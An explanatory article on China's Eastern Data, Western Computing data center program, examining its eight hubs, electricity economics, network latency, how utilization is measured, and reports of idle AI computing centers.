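# Underused capacity in China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program

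## What the program set out to do and how use is measured

Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese national program that began in February 2022. It aims to concentrate data centers in eight regional hubs and to serve part of the demand from the crowded eastern seaboard with servers in the interior. A data center is a building that houses racks of servers and the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), leads the program, and its officials compare it to the canals and power lines that carry water and electricity across the country. From 2024 on, Chinese and foreign reports described many of the new centers as largely idle. Interpreting those reports requires knowing what work the planners intended for each hub, how far data can travel before the distance matters, and what "utilization"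 percentages measure.

### Eight hubs, four of them remote

The founding document is a 2021 plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (roughly, an implementation plan for national computing hubs). According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the Eastern Data Western Computing Plan*, four agencies issued it: the NDRC, the internet regulator, the energy administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and computing infrastructure. In February 2022 they approved construction of the hubs and plans for ten smaller clusters inside them. Sun Wei, an NDRC official, justified the program in China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) on the grounds that most data centers were in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of both. Sun also expected related industries to follow the data centers west, according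 to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022).

The cluster locations below follow Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

| Hub | Clusters | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Near Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Qingpu (Shanghai); Wuhu | In or near large cities |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
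| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu New Area; Chongqing | In large inland cities |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger and Ulanqab (one cluster) | Remote |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote |
| Guizhou | Gui'an New Area | Remote |

Only the last four hubs are remote. Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*, counted five western hubs because Chengdu and Chongqing are in the west. But more than 50 million people live in that region, and the 2021 plan groups it with the three eastern hubs as a place with many local users. The remote hubs also differ in how remote they are. Ulanqab is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, while Zhongwei is more than 1,200 km from the metropolis its data centers are supposed to serve.

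By the end of March 2026, the eight hubs held over 80% of China's intelligent computing capacity, the kind that AI chips supply, according to Wang and Wu (2026) in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*. That figure does not measure how much computing went west, because it covers the outskirts of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou as well as the Gobi fringe. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, by Irene and Nick at the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists the provinces with the most chips in 2025 data from a research institute under MIIT. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Irene and Nick conclude that most of the building went to the edges of rich eastern cities. "Fake" fits the program's slogan, but it is a harsh word for the program itself, whose design put half the hubs in populous regions from the start.

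The agencies' 2021 plan also divides computing tasks by urgency. Clusters in general handle tasks that need a quick reply: industrial control, finance, disaster warnings, telemedicine, video calls and AI inference (running a trained model to answer users). The four remote hubs give priority to tasks that can wait, namely back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. Data centers inside cities handle the most urgent tasks, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars.

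The plan, which predates ChatGPT by more than a year, does not mention training, the computation that builds an AI model. The idea that western hubs should train models came later. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for the western hubs to have intelligent computing centers, the Chinese term for data centers that house mainly AI chips. By 2026 a standards official was telling Wang and Wu that large-model training "can wait in line" while remote surgery cannot. Storage and training need very different machines, so this was a considerable change of purpose for regions that had already started to build.

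Wang Jiandong, a planning official at the State Information Center, told Yang and He (2022), in *释放发展潜能 "东数西算"算力向西火热挺进*, that one of the program's original aims was to raise the share of racks in use in central and western data centers. Sixth Tone reported that the share in 2021 was as low as about 30% in the west, compared with around two-thirds in the east. In their 2021 plan, the four agencies warned against a rush to build that would throw supply and demand out of balance, and told the clusters to set entry standards for new projects, including one for racks in use.

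### The energy case and its denominator

The economic case for locating data centers in the west rested mostly on electricity. Irene and Nick report that in 2022 the east held 80% of China's computing while the west held 70% of its renewable energy. They also report the NDRC's argument that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs, but object that it is only about 5% of an AI facility's total cost over three years.

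The 5% comes from an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Zakaria adds up three years of costs for a facility in China with a power supply of 400 megawatts (MW), about the size of the largest AI data centers at the time. Construction costs $2.4 billion, Huawei's AI hardware nearly $4.2 billion, electricity about $350 million, and staff about $33 million. The cost of water is negligible. Electricity is 5% of the total of roughly $6.9 billion. Excluding construction and hardware, it is about 90% of the remaining cost.

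The two percentages are consistent because they have different denominators. The NDRC divides the power bill by the cost of running an existing center, while Zakaria divides it by the cost of building, equipping and running one. The second comparison is more useful to a company choosing a site, since it still has to pay for everything. If western power were a third cheaper (an invented figure), the company would save about $117 million over three years, or 1.7% of the total cost. Zakaria assumes that the chips are busy 60% of the time. If the remote site had trouble finding customers and that figure fell to 59%, the cost of each unit of work would rise by about 1.7%, canceling the saving.

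Electricity's 5% share depends on the assumptions. If the same building were filled with Nvidia's H200 chips, for which Zakaria estimates a bill of $13.8 billion, the share would drop to about 2%. If the Huawei machines were kept for six years instead of three, it would rise to nearly 10%. A storage and backup center spends far less on chips, and a landlord who rents out racks leaves the tenants to buy the servers, so electricity is a larger share of costs for both. The NDRC's argument therefore suits the storage hubs of the 2021 plan better than the AI centers that came later.

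Zhang, Li and Wang found in *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* that moving computing west could save significant energy, but that the carbon benefit varied greatly by route and the economic benefit disappeared when they counted costs more fully. The state has a reason beyond cost savings to want data centers in the west. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads the current five-year energy plan as a sign that Beijing sees them as domestic buyers for its renewable power.

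### Training, inference and network delay

Distance offsets some of the advantage of cheap power, but how much depends on the work. To train a model, a company sends its data to the center once. Thousands of chips then exchange intermediate results within the site for weeks before the finished model is sent out. A few dozen extra milliseconds on the way in or out make no difference. During inference, however, every request travels from the user to the center and every answer travels back. The travel time, called network delay or latency, adds to each user's wait.

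The speed of light sets the minimum network delay. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about two-thirds as fast in glass fiber, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). A signal therefore needs 0.5 ms to cross 100 km of fiber and 1 ms for the round trip.

| Route | Distance | One way | Round trip | Round trip at 1.5 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab to Beijing | 350 km | 1.75 ms | 3.5 ms | about 5 ms |
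| Guiyang to Shanghai | about 1,500 km | 7.5 ms | 15 ms | 22.5 ms |
| Urumqi to Shanghai | about 3,300 km | 16.5 ms | 33 ms | 49.5 ms |

Guiyang is the city next to the Gui'an cluster. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, lies outside the hubs and serves here as an extreme case.

Real routes are longer than straight lines on the map because cables follow roads and railways and traffic detours through exchange points. Every switch also adds a little delay. The last column uses a target from MIIT's 2023 plan, under which the delay between clusters should be no more than 1.5 times the theoretical value by 2025. Delays were worse than that at the start. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, a 2022 analysis by Groenewegen-Lau for the Berlin institute MERICS, reports that a ping between hubs took about 50 ms, and that data packets in the northwest often got lost, which caused further delays.

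The program's best-known target is a latency limit of 20 ms, which permits twice the distance if it is measured one way rather than round trip. The 2021 plan specifies one-way (单向), end-to-end latency and applies the limit "in principle" to clusters that handle real-time work. MIIT's *构建以新型数据中心为核心的智能算力生态体系* (2021), the ministry's explanation of its own three-year plan, also specifies "one way" and sets a deadline of the end of 2023 for data centers in the hubs. Neither text identifies the two ends of the connection.

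The 20 ms limit is one way, so it allows 4,000 km of fiber, or about 2,700 km after dividing by the factor of 1.5 for real routes. If it were mistakenly read as a round-trip limit, it would allow only 2,000 km of fiber, or about 1,300 km after the same adjustment. The distance from Guiyang to Shanghai falls between the two adjusted figures, so Guizhou can serve Shanghai for real-time work under the one-way limit but couldn't under a round-trip one. Ulanqab could serve Beijing even under the plan's stricter limit for centers inside cities, which is 10 ms one way. Delay may still have kept customers away from the west, even where the target permitted them to use it.

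Groenewegen-Lau compares the 50 ms ping with the 20 ms target, but a ping measures the round trip and the target is one-way. The one-way latency was about 25 ms, so the network missed its target by about 5 ms, not 30. China Mobile's Hubei branch now advertises 10 ms between Wuhan and the eight hubs. Wang and Wu report this figure without saying whether it is one-way or round-trip. It can only be one-way, because Wuhan is some 1,100 km from the Inner Mongolian cluster and light in fiber needs 11 ms for that round trip.

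### Three measures of use

Chinese officials usually quote the rack-up rate (上架率). *名词解释*, an official glossary on the Beijing city government's website, defines a data center's "utilization rate" as the number of racks in actual use divided by the total number of racks, and gives "rack-up rate" as another name for it. One English translation of MIIT's 2023 plan calls it the "availability rate". The rate doesn't measure how heavily the equipment in those racks is used.

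In 2021, MIIT began measuring the country's computing capacity in exaflops (one exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second) because the number of racks no longer described what data centers could do. The ministry argued that electrification, similarly, is better measured by the amount of electricity than by the number of power plants. However, it continued to measure utilization by counting racks.

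Two other measures come closer to showing actual use. The allocation rate is the share of installed computing power that has been assigned to customers, and the effective utilization rate is the share that is doing productive work. At a conference in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, proposed using both alongside the rack-up rate. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* explains that a GPU, the type of processor most common in AI work, can be installed in a rack and assigned to a customer without steadily completing any tasks. For example, if a firm rents a block of GPUs for a year but runs them only in office hours, they count as allocated even though they sit idle every night.

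An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the measures can be. Take a center with 1,000 identical racks.

- Racks in use: 600, a rack-up rate of 60%.
- Of those 600, racks whose computing power has gone to customers: 80%, or 480.
- Of those 480, racks doing productive work at a given moment: 50%, or 240.

Effective utilization of the whole center is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. The Chinese government's 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a national minimum rack-up rate of 60% for the end of 2025. The center meets that minimum even though about three-quarters of its capacity is idle. A newspaper could correctly report its utilization as either 60% or 24%.

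However, the lower figure should be compared with something less than 100%, because GPUs are idle part of the time even in a fully rented center. In ChinaTalk's cost estimate, Zakaria assumes that GPUs are busy about 80% of the time in training and closer to 40% in inference, where the load rises and falls with the number of users. On those assumptions, an inference center with every rack full and every chip rented out would have an effective rate of about 40%. The invented center's 24% is a little over half of that, and less than a third of the roughly 80% that a busy training center would reach.

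## The building boom and the reports of idle centers

Western China had empty racks before the program began. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia started building large data centers around 2015, and two months after the program's launch China Electronics News (2022) put the rack-up rate of western centers at under 50%. The newspaper added that low occupancy wasted the west's energy advantage, and that the key to the program was whether companies that invested there could avoid losing money. Reports from 2024 or 2025 of half-filled western racks therefore do not by themselves show that the program made things worse. After 2022, construction grew and the new centers increasingly held AI chips. These chips cost far more than the building around them, so leaving a room full of them idle loses much more money than leaving racks empty.

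### Who built, and why

Construction started quickly. In Qingyang, the remote cluster in Gansu, Yang and He counted seven projects begun in the first half of 2022, with total investment of nearly 2 billion yuan. The state carriers China Mobile and China Telecom were among the builders. The city's plan called for 150,000 new standard racks by the end of 2023. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those racks could draw 375 megawatts, nearly as much as the 400-megawatt AI facility in ChinaTalk's cost estimate.

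According to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, officials in poorer inland provinces hurried to build data centers because they saw them as a way to attract investment, raise regional GDP and improve their own political standing. They offered subsidies, cheap rent, tax breaks and help with housing. Shaanxi, which was not in the program, built 22 large data centers and three big-data parks with millions of yuan in subsidies, hoping to become a hub later. Xi Jinping eventually criticized this kind of duplication.

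These incentives reward construction, which counts toward a province's investment figures even if no one uses the building. They also discourage eastern cities from sending work west. Wang Jiandong, the State Information Center official who wanted the program to fill western racks, told Yang and He in 2022 that eastern and inland cities should share the resulting GDP and tax revenue. Without such a deal, a city that encourages its companies to compute in another province gives up part of its tax base.

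The Strategist's main example of the cost is Guizhou, which has not made a profit on its data centers despite large subsidies. The province also has heavy debts and corruption problems in its big-data industry. The article also cites Guizhou's GDP rank of 22nd among China's regions, but this is weak evidence because a province can rank low for many reasons, and the rank doesn't show where Guizhou would be without its data centers.

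Private investors joined in partly because they expected government and state-owned firms to buy the output. A project manager at a server company told Reuters in July 2025 that investors and local governments, counting on these customers, tended to build without considering what the market needed. Suppliers also pushed for construction. In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, warned that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans, Che reported in *Tech war* that October. An employee of a Chinese AI chip start-up told Che that provincial governments gave little thought to how a center would operate once it was finished.

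Some of the new builders came from other industries. In May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far northeast, signed a deal with a construction company from Hainan, in the far south, to invest 14 billion yuan in a data center. According to Irene and Nick, China Economic Weekly compared the rush to build computing parks in Ningxia, Xinjiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to real estate development, in which builders assume that buyers will come. But tenants of an AI center, unlike those of an ordinary building, need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. In September 2024, Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cited Chinese media investigations that found operators who lacked the skills for complex AI work, along with excess capacity and inflated demand forecasts.

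Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. By late July 2025, the 2025 total had reached 12.4 billion yuan, most of it in Xinjiang, which is outside the program's hubs.

Cancellations also rose, from 11 projects in 2023 to over 100 in the 18 months before the article. Reuters took this as a sign that local governments were growing worried about their returns. That may be right, but the later figure covers a longer period. It works out to about 67 cancellations a year, six times the 2023 level, while annual spending had grown tenfold. Unless the typical project also became much larger, a given project may have been no more likely to be cancelled than before. Checking this would require knowing how many projects started in each period.

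### What the idleness figures measure

The lowest reported utilization figure is under 5%. Che took it from a State Information Center report on the public cloud. It measures the use of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, on privately held machines. A company that owns its servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour, so low average use is normal. The low figure also makes the public cloud look better by comparison, an obvious source of potential bias in a report on the subject. The figure doesn't cover GPUs or show how many AI centers had customers, although it appeared in an article about a glut of these centers.

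The best-known figure for idle capacity is 80%. In December 2024 the Chinese business site 36Kr reported that 80% of GPUs could not be rented out. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review published a similar figure in English. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), the magazine cited Chinese news outlets for the claim that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. 36Kr was one of those outlets, so the two reports do not confirm each other. The figures also differ in meaning. Unrented GPUs lower the allocation rate, while "computing resources" could include storage, ordinary servers and empty racks. "Up to 80%" is also a maximum, so the average could be much lower.

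In its own reporting, MIT Technology Review spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers, and they described new facilities standing empty. Their accounts are good evidence that the problem existed and that builders were in trouble, but they can't support a national percentage because a contractor knows only a handful of sites.

Reuters estimated, based on four sources, that centers were running at 20% to 30% of capacity, but the article does not define the rate. In AI training, engineers often compare the calculations a model uses with the theoretical maximum of the chips. CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, reports in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), its study of how AI computing centers serve users, that 40% to 50% is quite a good result by this measure. If Reuters' sources meant something similar, 20% to 30% would describe busy but badly tuned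 machines. More likely they meant the share of capacity in use, since they were discussing a glut. The Strategist later gave the same range for some western centers and compared it with the government's goal of more than 60%, but that goal is for racks in use, so the figures may not be comparable.

One case includes enough detail for calculations. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, described an intelligent computing center that a western city had built more than 20 km outside town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Irene and Nick report that the center had a rack-up rate below 50%, that less than 30% of its installed server capacity was in use, and that it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

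With half the racks filled and the servers in them 30% used, the center would do 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the work it was designed for, assuming the missing servers would have been similar to the installed ones. Both figures are upper limits, so the true share was lower. A full inference center, at the 40% utilization that ChinaTalk assumes, would do more than two and a half times as much work as this one. If operating costs hardly fall when machines are idle, each unit of work here costs more than two and a half times as much as at the full center, before counting the purchase of the chips.

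Newspapers illustrating waste don't pick average centers, however, and CAICT's study includes examples of heavily used ones. In Ningbo, on the east coast, an AI and supercomputing center has reported computing use above 80% since it opened in January 2023, with over 40 client organizations. A small center in Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of central China, passed 80% within three months of going online with language models for tourism, schools and local government. CAICT chose these centers to show success, and it doesn't explain how they calculate their rates. Still, Lichuan is a useful exception because it is small, inland and far from the technology industry, much like the centers usually expected to fail.

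CAICT's general assessment is stronger evidence than its examples. The institute, which works for the ministry that promotes these centers, writes that use varies widely and that centers led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms have the most room for improvement. It also refers to a habit of valuing construction over operation. CAICT gives no percentage for either statement, but both agree with what the anonymous sources told reporters about who built the worst centers.

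### Idle centers outside the hubs

Many of the idle data centers were outside the hubs of Eastern Data, Western Computing, so they do not prove that the program failed, although foreign coverage has often treated them as proof. Zhengzhou, one of the cities with idle centers, is the capital of Henan in central China and belongs to no hub. Neither do Jixi, Shaanxi or Xinjiang. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Che that the idle government-backed centers tended to be away from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand, a description that fits hundreds of places outside the hubs.

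CAICT's figures suggest that most AI capacity was outside the hubs at the height of the complaints. At the end of March 2025, the eight hubs had 215.5 exaflops of computing power, of which 80.8%, or about 174 exaflops, was intelligent computing. That is roughly 22% of the national total for intelligent computing three months later, which was 788 exaflops.

This is hard to reconcile with the share of over 80% that Wang and Wu reported for March 2026. The national total had grown to 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), so a share of 80% means at least 1,270 exaflops in the hubs. The hubs would have had to expand sevenfold in a year. A change in what the agencies count as part of a hub seems more likely to explain much of the difference. Until the agencies explain it, neither share can be relied on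 to decide how much of the idle capacity belongs to the program.

Recent official figures mostly cover the size of data centers, not their rack-up rates. The government's 2024 action plan set a 60% national minimum for the end of 2025 and called for use in the hubs to be "significantly" above the national average. Global Times' summary of the National Data Administration's report for 2025 gives no rate to compare with either target, but it does give a total of more than 13.73 million standard racks. CAICT had counted 10.85 million in the middle of the year. If the two counts are comparable, China added almost 2.9 million racks in six months, and customers would have had to fill 1.7 million more to keep a 60% rate steady.

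The government has collected the missing data. In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a nationwide count of computing capacity. In its notice to companies, Shanghai asked for each site's rack-up rate, investment, number of chips and share of Chinese-made chips as of midnight on March 31, and forbade companies to disclose the data to outsiders. Officials therefore have a much better basis than reporters for judging how much capacity is idle, but have chosen not to publish the count.

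### SemiAnalysis's count of buildings

The most detailed outside survey came in September 2026 from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that covers chips and data centers. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) used data on individual buildings to count more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts (GW). They write that vacancy rates are high, that developers compete heavily on price, and that overbuilding exists alongside a shortage of AI capacity, but they reject the idea that "China is empty" as a lazy assumption.

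They explain that the Chinese industry began as "retail-first", serving many tenants who each rented a little space, and that AI then brought a few enormous tenants. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses. Such a company wants whole buildings with a large power supply, so racks scattered over dozens of half-empty sites are little use to it. The big technology companies also spend far more than the local governments in Reuters' documents. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about six times the state procurement that Reuters found for all of 2024.

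SemiAnalysis sells this data and the article advertises it, so the firm benefits if readers believe the free estimates are wrong. Its admission of high vacancy is somewhat more believable because it doesn't help the firm present the market as booming.

The survey's coverage is a bigger concern. Counts of Chinese data centers vary enormously with the definition:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
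|---|---|---|
| Che | AI data centers built or under construction, June 2024 | over 250 |
| Irene and Nick | Intelligent computing centers, late 2024 | nearly 150 operating, nearly 400 under construction or planned |
| The Strategist | Large and very large data centers in operation, 2024 | 633 |
| Reuters | Computing centers licensed by MIIT, June 2025 | at least 7,000 |
| Global Times | Facilities monitored by a national platform, 2025 | 1,129 |
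| Everlyn and colleagues | Facilities tracked by SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | over 1,000 |

If the 7,000 licensed centers are separate sites, SemiAnalysis tracks about one in seven of them. Its sample surely includes most of the largest centers, which hold much of the capacity. The thousands it leaves out are probably small, like the local centers that CAICT, HSBC's Fang and the newspapers describe as idle. The survey could therefore be right about the market as a whole but miss most of the idle centers.

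A forecast by the bank UBS can be used to make a rough estimate of occupancy across the whole country. GMT8 Press (2026) reports that UBS expects the power capacity in use at Chinese data centers to grow by 4.0 GW in 2026, 5.8 GW in 2027 and 6.7 GW in 2028, reaching 31 GW. Working back from that total gives 14.5 GW in use at the end of 2025 and 18.5 GW at the end of 2026, which is 60% to 77% of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW. The official total of 13.73 million racks, at 2.5 kilowatts each, amounts to 34 GW, which would put occupancy at the end of 2025 at only 42%.

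UBS may leave out centers that the state carriers and government agencies run for their own use, in which case 42% is too low. None of these percentages measures how busy the chips are. But the range suggests that much of China's capacity had no users in 2025, and that the 80% idleness in the headlines was far from typical.

Local governments have meanwhile kept building. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties are winning projects from major cities. In July 2026 Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan data and computing park on a barren island, to be finished by 2030. Its budget is four times the state procurement Reuters found nationwide in 2024. Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan center for training AI models and developing drugs. Some experts are again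 worried about overbuilding, this time in places close to customers.

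## Why the capacity did not match the demand

### Network delay by type of work

Critics often blame distance for the idle centers. In 2025 the project manager who described speculative building to Reuters also said that many centers, especially in the remote west, still missed the 20 ms target. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that building in remote provinces had lacked economic justification from the start, because the lower running costs came with worse performance and access. In March 2026 Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, reported that many eastern companies are reluctant to move their work west because of latency, according to Irene and Nick.

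Published delays between the hubs are shorter than these complaints suggest. CAICT wrote in November 2025 that connections between hubs had largely met the 20 ms target. The Belt and Road Portal, a government website, quotes a local expert who puts the delay from Qingyang to Beijing or Shanghai at under 15 ms. Delays from places outside the hubs can be much longer. China Daily (2026) reports a delay of about 50 ms from Hami, in Xinjiang, to Chongqing, compared with a limit of 30 ms for self-driving cars and telemedicine. The two cities are about 1,900 km apart, so light in fiber needs about 19 ms for the round trip. If the 50 ms is also for a round trip, most of it comes from detours and switching equipment, and a better network could reduce that part.

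Whether a delay loses customers depends on what they use the computing for. High-frequency trading firms compete over millionths of a second and put their servers in or next to the exchange, so they need far less delay than the 20 ms Reuters cites for them. Even Ulanqab is far too distant for these firms, and the 2021 plan kept their work in the cities anyway.

Online shopping and gaming are a more serious loss for the west. China Daily lists both, along with web access, as work that has to stay in the east. One reason is that a shopping site may query several databases one after another before it can show a page. If 40 queries (an invented number) each made a 22.5 ms round trip between Shanghai and Guiyang, the page would take 0.9 seconds longer to load. A company that moves only part of such a system west can therefore slow down the whole system.

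Chatbots are much less sensitive to distance because the model is slow. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a running comparison of AI services, the Chinese company DeepSeek takes a median of 1.29 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It then produces about 99 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes another five seconds. The round trip between Guiyang and Shanghai is less than 2% of the wait for the first token and about 0.4% of the wait for the full answer. Opening a new secure connection typically adds two more round trips, which raises the network's share of the wait for the first token to about 5%. The 1.29 seconds includes the tester's own network delay, but even if that were 0.3 seconds, the model would still account for most of the wait.

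A nearby center can also be slower than a distant one if it is busy. Martin and Dogar (*WANSpec*, 2026) timed more than 900,000 requests to a small language model in Amazon's data centers around the world. The typical request was fastest when it stayed in its own region. But in three regions, one British and two American, the slowest 5% of local requests took longer than the slowest 5% sent to another continent. Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues for the chips, because network delays were steady in their second round of measurements. An idle center has no queue, so the western centers' emptiness could be an advantage for this kind of work.

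CAICT sets the acceptable delay at about 50 ms for text chat, 100 ms for spoken conversation with robots and 200 ms for generating images or video. It doesn't define the delay, but 50 ms can't be the whole wait for an answer if DeepSeek takes more than a second to start responding. If CAICT means the network's round trip, data centers in Guizhou easily meet these limits, and even those in Urumqi could just about meet them for users in Shanghai. Delay to the user hardly matters for training.

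Delay therefore explains why shops, games and traders stayed in the east, but it is a poor explanation for idle AI chips. Distance causes other problems, though. Groenewegen-Lau reported that corporate customers worried about security and convenience as well as latency. Data centers in Zhongwei were two-thirds idle in 2021, when the surrounding province of Ningxia was planning to expand from 30,000 racks to 720,000 by 2025. Staff are also harder to find in the west. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report that placed 87.5% of China's data center specialists in the north, east and south of the country.

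### Did computing move west?

Irene and Nick argue that China has only a handful of western centers, which serve the inference needs of a thinly populated region. But BloombergNEF, an energy research group, found in September 2026 that more than half of China's planned data center projects were in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. BloombergNEF expects this region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028.

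The two findings are compatible because Irene and Nick used 2025 data on installed chips, while BloombergNEF was describing future projects. BloombergNEF notes that the north and northwest have a much smaller operating fleet. It expects the region to hold perhaps a third of national capacity in active use by 2030, which would leave about two-thirds elsewhere. The cancellations Reuters counted show that some planned projects will never open.

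But Irene and Nick's description of western centers as serving local users doesn't fit Inner Mongolia. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that the region had 326 of China's 2,450 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of July 2026. That is 13% of the total for a region with less than 2% of the population. Li and Yuan add that more than 60% of the region's computing capacity goes to Beijing, though this figure doesn't measure how much of that capacity is in use.

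In August 2026, two clusters held almost 90% of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity. Ulanqab had 172 exaflops and the Horinger New Area, outside the regional capital Hohhot, had 150, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) puts the regional total that month at 363 exaflops, nearly four times what it had been less than two years earlier.

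Ulanqab attracts data centers mainly because it has western power prices and is close to Beijing. Electricity there costs about 0.32 yuan (under five US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to an employee of the cloud company UCloud interviewed in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (Zhang, 2026). The round trip to Beijing takes about 4 ms, according to Hong Kong's The Standard, close to the physical minimum of 3.5 ms for the 350 km distance. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data center operations, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that companies used to prefer Zhangjiakou, which is closer to the capital, because online shopping, payments and games needed quick responses. AI servers use far more power per rack and tolerate slightly more delay, so Ulanqab is now close enough. Wang expects training to keep moving west while companies build inference centers in the east.

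A large project there can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates from satellite images that the data center company VNET began clearing land for one campus in March 2024, had one building running in July 2025 and had four by December. The computing equipment in those four could draw 221 megawatts, and Epoch AI projects 700 megawatts by late 2027. It believes the chips are Huawei's and speculates that ByteDance may be the user. VNET has described the campus as handling training work.

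Yet even Ulanqab has many idle racks. Zhang reports that 460,000 of the 720,000 racks in its main industrial zone are in operation. That is 64%, barely above the 60% national minimum if "in operation" means the same as "in use". The other 260,000 are more than Qingyang planned to have in total by the end of 2023. A place that builds this fast will always have new halls waiting for servers, so its rack-up rate can be low without a shortage of customers. The same rate would be much more worrying in a town where construction has stopped.

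Ulanqab's success is also weak evidence about the other remote hubs. Zhongwei and Qingyang have cheap power too, but neither is within 350 km of a large city with an AI market like Beijing's. The largest moves west were to the part of the west nearest the capital, which roughly matches Irene and Nick's own argument that data centers spread outward from rich cities.

### What DeepSeek changed

Many of the newer centers had also been planned for a disappearing group of customers, firms that wanted to rent GPUs to train their own models. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese companies hurried to buy AI chips, and investors built centers to serve these firms. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that companies and governments announced more than 500 data center projects between late 2023 and early 2024.

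In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost. Anyone could download and adapt R1, so smaller companies had little reason to train a large model from scratch. According to Sixth Tone, the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, reported that only 10% of the 144 companies that registered to develop large models in 2024, or about 14, were still investing in large-scale training. But companies register models to offer them to the public, and some of the 144 may never have trained one from scratch. Even before R1, there were probably fewer large training customers than investors thought.

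Adapting a model for a particular job, called fine-tuning, takes far less computing than the initial training, or pre-training. CAICT matches each kind of work to a size of center:

| Work | Scale of center | What customers need most |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters or more | About 10,000 high-end chips in one cluster, at least an exaflops | Fast links between chips; weeks of running without failure |
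| Fine-tuning a model with around ten billion parameters or fewer | About 100 petaflops (a tenth of an exaflops) | Low cost; help with data and software |
| Inference | About 100 petaflops | Large memory; many tokens per second; short delays |

A small center has too few chips to take over pre-training. By CAICT's figures, GPT-4 took 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips 100 days to train. A 100-petaflop center holds about 320 such chips and would need more than 21 years to do the same work, even if nothing went wrong and the chips ran equally efficiently.

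CAICT says that fine-tuning of smaller models makes up 90% of training cases. Local centers are often about the right size for this work, but it can be a small part of the computing used for training, since a single pre-training run uses as much as thousands of fine-tuning jobs. A center that loses one tenant who rented everything for three months may need dozens of smaller tenants to replace it. It also has to charge differently, since CAICT found that operators usually price pre-training by the server and month, but fine-tuning and inference by the chip and hour. And it needs a sales staff, a cloud platform and engineers who can help beginners, none of which it needed when it had one expert customer.

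Some centers adapted to the change. The center in the mountain town of Lichuan, which passed 80% use within three months, gained work from the same DeepSeek release that supposedly took work away from other centers. It installed DeepSeek's models in February 2025, alongside a model from the Chinese company iFlytek.

### Mixed chips and missing software

Another obstacle is that a program written for one brand of AI chip often runs poorly, or not at all, on another. Nvidia's chips use a software system called CUDA, while Huawei's use CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names this incompatibility and network delay as the main hurdles to selling idle capacity. Many centers contain both brands, according to Reuters. CAICT reports that Chinese chips rose from 15% of the country's AI chip market in 2023 to 30% in 2024, so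 more equipment needed adapted software just as customers were becoming smaller and less expert.
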